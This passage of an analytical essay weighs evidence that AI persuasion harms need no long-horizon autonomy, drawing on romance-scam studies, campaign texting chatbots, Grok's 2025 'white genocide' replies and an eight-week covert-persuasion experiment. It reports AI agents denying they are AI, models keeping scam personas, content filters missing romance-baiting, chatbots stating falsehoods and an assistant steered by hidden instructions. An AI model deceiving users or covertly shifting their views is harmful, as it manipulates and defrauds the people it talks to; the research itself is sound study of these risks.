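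The compliance result is less certain than the trust result. The paper gives no p-value for it, and with so few participants, its significance depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test for paired answers gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, which is weak evidence of any difference. The two apps and the pretexts for them also differed, so some participants may simply have preferred a productivity tool to a puzzle.

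The experiment also doesn't show that AI is better than real scammers. Gressel and colleagues point out that the human partners in the study lacked months of practice and the desperation of forced labour. Participants had also agreed to talk every day, and their partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably made any request seem safer. Installing a free app is a small request, whereas a victim of the real scam may hand over a lifetime's savings. Nobody in the experiment lost any money, so 46% is not an estimate of how many people an AI could defraud.

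The experiment does show that the agent could keep up a relationship for a week. It made mistakes that should have exposed it, such as forgetting a participant's name and introducing itself twice, but people accepted excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today." One participant asked the agent outright whether it was using AI to answer, and believed the denial. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Hindsight probably helped them, and anything they had noticed during the week had not stopped them from trusting the agent.

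Measured against the four tasks of a campaign, the AI did the persuasion and part of the work of continuity:

| Task | Scam compounds using AI | The week-long experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Managers and their playbooks | Researchers, who wrote an agenda for each day |
| Persuasion | Workers, with AI drafting and translating | AI |
| Delivery | Workers, through bought identities and phone numbers | Researchers, who recruited the participants |
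| Continuity | Workers and saved chat histories | Software that stored the messages, with summaries written by AI |

### A script in place of a plan

Whether this agent had long-horizon autonomy is debatable. It ran for seven days, answered messages without being told how to answer each one, and restarted lapsed conversations. A person doing the same job would have worked on and off all week. Gressel and colleagues call it an autonomous agent.

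But each participant had to spend only 105 minutes of that week in conversation. The model never had to pursue an aim from the first day to the last, because the software gave it new instructions every morning. The researchers had chosen the participants, the order of topics, the favour and the day to ask for it. Long-horizon autonomy includes planning a task as well as finishing it, so this is better described as a case without it.

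Someone could still define autonomy loosely enough to include the agent. The experiment would then not refute the necessity version of the coupling claim, but the claim would be harder to use in a safety policy. An autonomy threshold would have to include an early-2025 chat model with a timer and a file of notes. Thresholds for models that can automate AI research are set far above that level.

The scam still requires long-range planning, but it is so repetitive that managers can do the planning in advance and write it into a reusable script. A syndicate can use one script on thousands of strangers, whereas winning the confidence of a particular minister would take a plan that fitted him and changed as he reacted. Workers move on from anyone who asks too many questions or answers too rarely, so the syndicate mostly selects people who suit the script instead of adapting the script to them.

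The human workers' job also required little planning before AI arrived. Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam centre in Myanmar. He had four days to make each victim fall in love with "Ella", a 28-year-old Singaporean, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. "Everyone is a robot there," he said. If a frightened newcomer can do this work from a script, it does not require the ability to run a long project.

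The sinker is harder to script. Insiders thought this stage too important to delegate to AI, since the operator has to improvise, read the victim's mood and answer sudden resistance. A defender of the coupling claim could rightly say that the harm happens here, where a skilled person is still in charge. But that doesn't rescue the necessity version, because a few senior operators could take money from far more people if AI steadily supplied victims who already trusted them.

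### AI in working scams

Koorimannil's account suggests how large that supply could be. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American companies' AI models. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month. At 100 people every four days, he could have courted fewer than a thousand of them, so most must have received little more than opening messages. His deadline also makes the experiment's seven-day length seem less artificial, though the theft itself may take much longer.

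C4ADS (2026), a security nonprofit that worked with the Associated Press, examined two sets of tools used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One product manages conversations on 15 platforms, generates automatic replies, tracks targets and passes victims from one scammer to another. Another has a role-playing chatbot, powered by GPT-4, to which users can add industry knowledge so they can pose as experts. These products do much of the record-keeping and let managers keep control of the scam. Buyers of such tools took in tens of millions of dollars, according to a blockchain analysis reported in the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*. The software also has legitimate uses, and the analysis does not show how much of the money the scammers would have made without AI.

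Some operations have used AI more extensively than the insiders described. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia using both manual ChatGPT prompting and an automated chatbot. Sophia (2026) reported in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* that, by OpenAI's estimate, the agency probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The operators advertised the service, then pressed men who joined to complete tasks that required large payments.

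Anthropic disrupted a network that built dating apps for fraud. More than 4,700 AI personas on the apps interacted with 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. The operators of such an app don't have to look for victims one by one, because lonely people sign up and start talking.

The cost barrier that insiders described also seems to be falling. In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) tested AI agents running romance scams in a simulated online environment. Very small models could not run the scam independently, and the safeguards of frontier models held up. Moderately sized open models, though well behind the frontier, could run the scam and complied with requests to do so, cutting costs by more than 90% compared with human labour.

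Gressel and colleagues had found commercial safeguards less effective. They gave three companies' models their scam persona and asked each one questions such as "Are you a bot?" None disclosed that it was an AI. The team also ran 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations through three content filters, which identified none of them correctly. One of the filters caught 97.6% of tax scams, which contain threats and demands, whereas romance-baiting messages seem kind until the scammer seeks money. The later result may reflect newer models or a test in which the fraud was easier to see, but a filter that checks one message at a time will have difficulty detecting a scam whose messages are mostly friendly.

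### Whether many separate losses amount to severe harm

Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *Scams in the US are at a record high*, describe a widower, Simon, who went online for company after his wife of 43 years died. Within months, a scammer posing as "Emily" took $800,000 from him. He was left with $185,000 of debt and extra taxes on the savings he had withdrawn. Another scammer then offered to help him recover the money for a fee. The loss was catastrophic for Simon but far too small to meet a society-wide threshold.

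Reported losses from scams of all kinds reached a record $15.9 billion, and estimates of the annual total exceed $500 billion, according to Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026). The higher figure would meet even OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, but it includes every kind of fraud, most of which may not involve AI. OpenAI's lower 2026 threshold of $1 billion applies to a single incident, and it is unclear whether thousands of thefts by one syndicate would count as one. Either way, the tens of millions of dollars linked to the AI tools in the Associated Press investigation are well below $1 billion.

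One reason to leave such losses out of capability thresholds is that romance-baiting was a huge business before language models. A threshold should count only what AI adds, and nobody has measured that. Another reason is that banks, police and social media companies can respond while the losses build up, though they have not done so very effectively. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators.

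Still, reaching people one at a time does not make the harm smaller, and cheaper conversation could change who gets hurt. Syndicates now drop people with little money, because weeks of a worker's time cost more than the syndicate could take from them. If the conversation cost a tenth as much, many of those people would become worth defrauding, even with no improvement in AI's ability to plan.

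## Campaign chatbots: one conversation with each of many voters

A romance scammer may spend weeks talking to each victim and wants a great deal from them. An election campaign may want only a changed mind or a trip to the polls from each voter, but it wants this from thousands of people at once. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used AI chatbots to exchange text messages with voters who replied.

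A single campaign chatbot can talk briefly with many voters, so small effects could add up even if the AI doesn't plan. The total effect depends on how much one conversation influences a voter, how long that influence lasts, and how many voters will talk to a chatbot.

### AI texting in the 2026 elections

An early example came in April's race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a Democratic-aligned group, hired the company Convos to text undecided voters and offer them a conversation about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (Wisconsin Public Radio, 2026) reports that, according to the group, more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded. In one message, the sender introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions any time before the vote. Taylor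 won easily, but the figures do not show whether the chatbot gained her any votes.

People supplied the chatbot's information. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos trained its AI on Taylor's voting history, her policy positions and the election details that voters asked about. Convos co-founder Andrew Missey said in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that other clients provide candidate biographies, platforms and event information. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that a person writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and that the AI steps in when the recipient engages.

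From then on, the AI conducts the conversation. It can hold thousands of conversations in a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in heavily Republican West Virginia, used the chatbots even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lack local support. He saw them as another way to make people feel that his campaign was listening.

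Staff still plan the campaign, and the AI takes over the work of a volunteer canvasser. The AI also does some record-keeping. Subtext, a texting company, advertises a product that adds every exchange to the voter's file and sorts voters into audiences for later messages. These records can improve the next round of texts, but the first round works without them. In Wisconsin, a chatbot could have done the job even if it kept no information about a voter after the last message.

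Most figures on how voters respond come from companies that sell the service or groups that paid for it.

| Who reported the figures | Texts sent | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, on the Wisconsin race | Over 1.1 million | Over 10,000 people replied (about 0.9%) |
| Vector Political, on its work in 2026 | 2.5 million | 20,000–30,000 conversations (about 1% of texts) |
| Vendors of an AI texting service, on a campaign focused on Washington | Nearly 71,000 | 2% replied |

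The last row comes from CMOtech, a trade news site, which also reported that the campaign's texts and follow-up conversations brought in 115 donations. Vector Political's figures are harder to reconcile. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the firm, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond, which would be at least 125,000 replies to 2.5 million texts. Most of those replies must have been too short to count as conversations, and some were presumably requests to stop. Subtext's product reached a peak response rate of 4.77%, which the company called nearly five times the industry standard. That puts the standard rate near 1%, similar to the rate in Wisconsin.

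### What one conversation can change

Two large studies from 2025 tested whether a short chat with an AI can shift political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 language models. The experiments compared eight persuasive strategies. Instructing the model to supply information worked best, moving people 2.26 percentage points further than simply instructing it to persuade.

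Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* at the same time, was about candidates. According to AIhub's account of both papers, the researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that promoted one side or the other, then measured changes in their opinions and voting intentions. They ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. In the US experiment, the shifts were often only a few points on a 0–100 scale. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbots appeared to do best with people who had opposed the candidate, and arguments based on facts worked better than discussion of personality. The chatbots got some facts wrong, although the researchers had told them to be truthful.

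Neither study directly compared the chatbots with the advertisements a campaign might otherwise buy. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made that comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, as part of two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In August 2025 they asked some participants whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. One group watched an unrelated video, another a 30–60 second campaign video in favour, and a third chatted with one of four AI models that argued in favour. The chats raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the campaign video.

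Chatting with an AI that argued against a $15 minimum wage raised other participants' opposition by 13.6 points. The comparison with advertising is weaker here because a technical fault replaced the campaign video with a blank page. The researchers therefore estimated the video's effect from an earlier study, at 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the two samples.

These effects are large for such a brief exchange, in which the median participant typed 68 words and received 614. But the researchers paid people to take part and measured their opinions immediately afterwards. A campaign would need voters to talk to the chatbot without being paid, and would need the effect to last until they vote.

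The experiment's date bears on the timing version of the coupling claim. Chen, Kalla and Le cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the leading model in November 2025 could complete tasks that take a professional almost five hours, with 50% reliability. All the models in the August experiment were older, so they could out-persuade an advertisement before any model could reliably do several days' work alone. This is evidence that persuasive skill can develop before long-horizon autonomy, though a chatbot that beats an advertisement is a long way from causing severe harm.

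The detection version holds up somewhat better. In an earlier experiment, chatbots from 2024 and early 2025 were only as persuasive as humans, so persuasiveness seems to have risen along with general ability. A developer tracking general ability might therefore have guessed that persuasiveness was rising too, but only roughly. xAI's Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's older o3 on a hard test of expert knowledge, yet it was the least persuasive of the four models overall, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive. Because that test measures knowledge rather than autonomy, this is only indirect evidence about what autonomy tests would miss.

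### AI against debaters and canvassers

Human persuaders are a fairer comparison for chatbots than advertisements are, because they can respond to what a voter says. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with five groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

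The human experts were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 as well as a bonus for each conversation. The AI still beat them by 4.6 points.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
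| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve statistically significantly.

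When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and reply length, its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Before that, it had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. If the lead had come from better planning, some of it should have remained, because the slower AI had just as many turns in which to carry out a plan.

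Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's lead came from how much information it gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the human and AI groups in the first two studies, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This is a correlation, and the restriction changed speed and length together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Short messages also leave less room for any argument, including a well-planned one, but the result gives no evidence that the AI won by planning further ahead.

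Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who received more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. Voters therefore cannot be relied on to notice when a campaign misleads them, but a campaign gains little by lying if true claims work as well.

An AI loses much of its advantage in a text-message campaign because the messages are short. Convos tells its clients' bots to write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question, so their messages are closer to the restricted AI's than to those of the AI that sent 294 words at a time. A very good volunteer might do as well in a single exchange of short texts. But with AI, the campaign can hold thousands of these exchanges in a day without recruiting thousands of very good volunteers.

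A shift on a 0–100 scale doesn't show that someone will act differently, but another experiment found that a chatbot can also affect behaviour, at least when no more than £1 is at stake. After chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

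### Multiplying one conversation by many

The total effect of a chatbot campaign is a product of four numbers:

lasting change = people contacted × share who converse × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

None of the four depends on any link between conversations. Someone has to choose the message and the phone numbers, but can do so once, before the first text goes out.

Suppose a campaign the size of Wisconsin's texts 1.1 million people and 10,000 of them, about 0.9%, have a conversation. The best-matched source for the other two numbers, the initial effect and the share of it that lasts, is an experiment with older models. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue for the same tuition policy with a sample of Americans, and surveyed them again five weeks later. Support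 initially rose by about 13 percentage points. On a five-point scale that averaged three related questions, the effect was 0.363 points immediately and 0.206 after five weeks, so about 57% of it lasted.

1,100,000 × 0.009 × 0.13 × 0.57 ≈ 730 people

Five weeks later, the campaign would have about 730 more supporters for its position than otherwise. This estimate makes the generous assumption that everyone who replied to a text talked for as long and as attentively as a paid participant. It also assumes that support fades at the same rate as the average score. The share of people supporting the tuition policy fell faster, from 13 percentage points above the comparison group to about 5, since someone can stay slightly more favorable to a policy but go from supporting it to being indifferent. At that rate, the campaign would have roughly 500 additional supporters.

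Much less of the effect lasts over longer periods. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their policy experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. At 14%, the Wisconsin-sized campaign would keep fewer than 200 people. The coupling argument is right that a single conversation has a bounded effect and that people drift back. But an election campaign can avoid much of this fading by sending its texts shortly before the vote, which takes little planning skill.

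Chen and colleagues also worked through a national example, based on a real advertisement that invited people on Meta's platforms to talk to a chatbot for $1. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. If the same share of 130 million American adults did so, there would be 1.1 million conversations and, with a lasting effect of 5 points, about 57,000 votes. The advertisement came from a university, which may have made people more willing to respond, so the researchers suggest this could be an upper bound.

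An extra 57,000 votes spread across the country would change few results, though a campaign could try to concentrate them in a close state. Even a changed result would not meet OpenAI's definitions of severe harm, and lawful campaigns are supposed to persuade voters. The calculation matters to the coupling claim because an operator with worse aims and a larger audience could multiply the effect of a harmful message, such as a false medical warning, in the same way.

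### What a persuaded voter costs

A campaign will use chatbots on a large scale only if they are worth the money. In 2025, Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots cost $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional advertising. The estimate was made with older models and depends heavily on one assumption.

The chatbot figures come from three ways of finding people to talk to:

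- Unpaid Meta advertisements cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With 5 cents each for running the model, that is $3.68 a conversation, or $74 per persuaded voter if one conversation in 20 has a lasting effect.
- Offering people $1 to chat brought the cost down to $2.64 a conversation and $53 a voter.
- On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation cost $2.39, or $48 a voter.

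For advertising, the researchers started from a price of $50 per 1,000 showings of a YouTube video. The video's lasting effect in the survey experiment was also about 5 points, but people watch more carefully when a researcher has told them to. So the team asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain outside a survey. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the lowest, which gives a cost of $100 per persuaded voter. Using the median would give about $7.

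They did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. Some discount seems right, even though a person who has chosen to talk to a chatbot is probably paying more attention than one waiting for a YouTube video to start. Chen and colleagues found signs in the transcripts that people on Prolific were more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came through Meta. Effects found in surveys also may not appear in the field. Kousser and colleagues studied a real campaign to raise trust in elections among conservative Texans in 2024 and found no increase in turnout or general confidence, although similar messages had large effects in surveys, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

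So the estimate is poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements. With newer models, the cost per voter would fall by about a third if the 20.3-point effect that Chen, Kalla and Le measured in 2025 faded at the same rate as the earlier 13-point effect. Chatbots would still be far more expensive than an advertisement at $7.

### Getting voters to reply

Judging by the cost estimates, the main weakness of this route is that most people ignore the invitation to talk to the chatbot. Running the model costs almost nothing, so nearly all the money goes on recruiting people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, and a campaign that talked to all of them would gain around 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and gain about 21,000 votes, even after a 99% discount for people who ignore the ad.

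Text messages have the same problem. Apple and other companies now offer filters that move campaign texts out of the main inbox. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, told NPR that she received up to five political messages a day, found them "super, super annoying" and had no idea who was sending them. Recipients only have to read ordinary campaign texts, and even these raise turnout just slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

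Better persuasion would not solve this, because if a conversation already moves 13 people in 100, even a perfect persuader could multiply that by less than eight. Only about 1% of people converse, so that share has far more room to grow. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that in mass persuasion generally, the number of people who see a message tends to vary much more than its persuasiveness does.

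Like covert operations, campaign chatbots lack an audience, and autonomy alone would not supply one. A campaign can pay for replies, as Chen and colleagues did, or a company can put the persuasion inside a product that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, so using one of these products would solve the audience problem. However, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests that covert steering inside an ordinary assistant may achieve far less than open argument.

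### Whether voters would resent it

Campaigns also risk annoying the people they want to win over. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK descriptions of campaign outreach on issues they considered very important. The descriptions varied in whether a person or an AI chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

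People in both countries judged AI outreach less acceptable, less beneficial, and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also thought worse of the organisation behind it and were more inclined to avoid its campaign in future. Persuasive outreach got a similar reaction even when it came from a human, so people resist campaign chatbots partly because the chatbots are trying to persuade them.

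Willingness to take part was the only measure on which AI outreach did not consistently do worse, so people may disapprove of a chatbot and still answer it. Participants only imagined being contacted, so the study does not measure how many would reply to a real text, but it gives no reason to expect the reply rate to fall sharply once campaigns disclose that they use AI. Missey said some voters ask more questions and talk longer when they know they are texting a machine, though he was describing his own product and called the evidence anecdotal.

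Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI does not seem to make it less persuasive either. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, half the chatbots introduced themselves as AI and half pretended to be human, and their persuasive effects did not differ significantly, either immediately or after five weeks. Honest campaigns therefore give up little persuasive power by disclosing, but labels will not do much to protect voters from a persuasive chatbot. North Dakota and California already require campaigns to disclose the use of a virtual assistant in the first message, and those rules do more to uphold voters' right to know than to limit persuasion.

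Voters' resentment may restrain established campaigns most, because they have a reputation to lose. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win provides texting tools to progressive groups, told NPR that the risks outweigh the benefits, since a voter could get a chatbot to say something horrific in the candidate's voice. Someone running a foreign influence operation under a false name would have no such reputation to protect.

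### When both sides have chatbots

If two rival campaigns use equally good chatbots to reach equally large audiences, their gains should roughly cancel out in the vote totals, with one side's 730 converts offsetting the other's. Most voters who reply would still hear only one side. With the same 1.1 million people on both lists and reply rates of 0.9%, fewer than 100 would talk to both chatbots if replying to one were unrelated to replying to the other, though the same talkative people might well answer both.

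This objection is strong for a presidential race, where both parties have money and will copy whatever works. It is weaker while the technology is new. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats, and Wilson suggested this was because Democrats worry more about AI's effects on the environment and unions. Convos had worked with only about ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. In a local race or a referendum, one side may have a chatbot that the other lacks. This imbalance need not favour the powerful, since a cheap chatbot could do more for an underdog like Parsi than for an incumbent who can already afford staff and advertisements.

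An even contest can also leave voters worse informed. Some of the AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. If both campaigns used the less accurate models, the election result might not change, but thousands of people on each side would pick up false beliefs. With the more accurate models, the same contest could teach voters something if they were able to absorb 37 claims in 15 minutes.

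Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when rival campaigns can all use the best models, power may pass to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions a model will argue for. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, no model refused to argue the position it was given. But a developer could tilt every contest in which campaigns relied on its model by making the model slightly more likely to refuse to argue for one side, or slightly worse at doing so.

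## A chatbot instructed to steer all its users: Grok and an eight-week experiment

The owner of a popular chatbot already has the audience that campaigns struggle to reach. About half of American adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. The owner can present an argument to the chatbot's users by adding it to the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before every conversation and that users normally do not see.

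### Grok's replies about South Africa

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers users who tag it on Musk's social network, X. For several hours it brought up "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white South Africans are victims of a campaign of extermination, in conversations about other things. Users had asked about video games, baseball and a streaming service's change of name (Newsday, 2025). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them, then began discussing attacks on white farmers.

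People noticed quickly because the replies were out of place. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because a chatbot's answers normally vary and these made nearly identical points each time. *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'* (NBC DFW, 2025) reports that CNBC got the same kind of reply from several accounts. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that some of Grok's replies attributed the behavior to instructions from xAI. Those replies are weak evidence, because chatbots can invent an account of their own instructions and Grok's answer had changed by the next morning.

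xAI gave its explanation nearly two days after the edit. An employee had made an "unauthorized modification" that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", in breach of company policy. xAI did not name the employee. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review. It also promised a monitoring team that would work around the clock, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

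The employee did all the planning in one edit, X supplied the audience, and no reply depended on an earlier one. Grok therefore needed no long-horizon autonomy, and a test of autonomy would have given no warning. The incident is much weaker evidence of persuasion. Nobody measured whether the replies changed any minds, and the replies that reporters quoted called the claim "highly debated" or "highly controversial" before listing what its supporters cite.

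Golbeck suspected that a mistake made the response appear far more often than its author intended. A more careful author would tell the chatbot to wait for a suitable moment. Platformer expected later attempts to be subtler and to fit the conversation better.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a careful instruction of this kind in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant much like ChatGPT, with web search and a voice mode, and emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom about 4,400 enrolled. Participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used. For four weeks, the researchers paid them to do weekly tasks with the new one, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their trust in it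 rose slightly.

In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions;
- 1,106 used the assistant without that instruction;
- 632 also used it without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a chatbot in the final survey.

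The researchers expected basic income to be an easy subject. Elected officials rarely discuss it, so many people's views are unsettled, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, as a response to unemployment caused by their products.

The assistant's instruction was to "gently guide the conversation" with one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and to leave the subject alone if no natural opening arose. The researchers had tuned the wording on participants' real messages, using a program that revises prompts. The model only had to recognise an opening within a single conversation.

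| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on views of basic income, in standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 (95% interval from just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |
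| Median length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Users' impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade them | 0.13 SD higher | 1.55 SD higher |

A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, so an effect of 0.034 SD is tiny compared with the differences between people. It was statistically significant on the researchers' preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), although the interval just touches zero. Covert persuasion therefore probably shifted people's answers, but about a tenth as much as one overt conversation did.

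In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, single conversations with the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted views of basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 SD, so the limited effect of the hidden instruction was not due to a lack of persuasive skill. A developer that tested only that skill would have badly overestimated what the models could achieve under the instruction.

Part of the tenfold gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas a user in the covert group might last have encountered the argument weeks before the survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument within 24 hours of the survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, still less than a third of the overt effect. This figure is only suggestive, because these people may have differed from the rest in other ways. Nobody knows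 how long either effect would have lasted, because Velez and colleagues cancelled a second survey after seeing how small the covert effect was.

The effect also did not detectably grow from week to week. Seven weekly surveys each asked one question about basic income, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, none of them statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against gradual persuasion than it seems, because each weekly estimate was too uncertain to rule out an effect of 0.034 SD, and for the first five weeks most of the group had not encountered the argument.

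### Why so few users encountered the argument

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see basic income mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. Most people were using the assistant for other things. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations, and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%. Other political subjects would have offered even fewer openings, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

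Each participant had about 18 conversations that a classifier flagged as possible openings to mention basic income, but the assistant mentioned it in only 11% of them. The instruction called for restraint, and a second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention seemed forced.

On 9 September the researchers put an economics story at the top of the product's existing daily news digest. A week later they added suggested topics about the economy and personal finance to the home page. All three groups saw the same features and could still talk about anything. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered basic income in at least one conversation. The researchers estimated that reaching that share at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks.

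The digest and the suggested topics gave the assistant more chances to act on its hidden instruction, although neither argued for anything. A company that wanted to steer its users could do the same with a news feed or a row of suggested questions. An observer who examined only the chatbot's answers would miss this part of the method.

A defender of the coupling claim could reply that the experiment shows how much being unable to plan limits a chatbot. An AI with long-horizon autonomy might lead a user towards a subject over several days instead of waiting for it to come up. That is possible, but two results suggest that more chances to discuss the subject would not have been enough to steer users.

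The first is that the argument had little effect even on the people who heard it. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives the effect on the people reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This is still only about a fifth of the overt effect. People whose earlier conversations had suggested many openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations during the experiment as those with few, but their views moved no further. To move views further, an AI that planned ahead would have to make fuller arguments as well as more frequent ones, which users would be more likely to notice.

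Some people in the covert group noticed even the restrained version. The group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11–0.13 SD on each question. Velez and colleagues argue that this commercial cost would deter companies. But the cost looks small, since the group did not send significantly fewer messages and trusted the assistant about as much as everyone else did. Participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which ordinary customers would have less reason to expect.

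### Multiplying a very small effect

Suppose a company's chatbot has 50 million American users who vote, and the owner wants a ballot measure to pass. At 1 percentage point per user, the result would be:

50,000,000 × 0.01 = 500,000 votes

A texting campaign on the scale of Wisconsin's would gain about 730 supporters. Going by the point estimates, the larger audience seems to more than make up for the weaker persuasion. But the interval around that 1 point runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the same multiplication gives anything from a loss of 800,000 votes to a gain of 1.85 million. A larger audience increases the uncertainty along with the estimate, and it isn't evidence that the effect is real.

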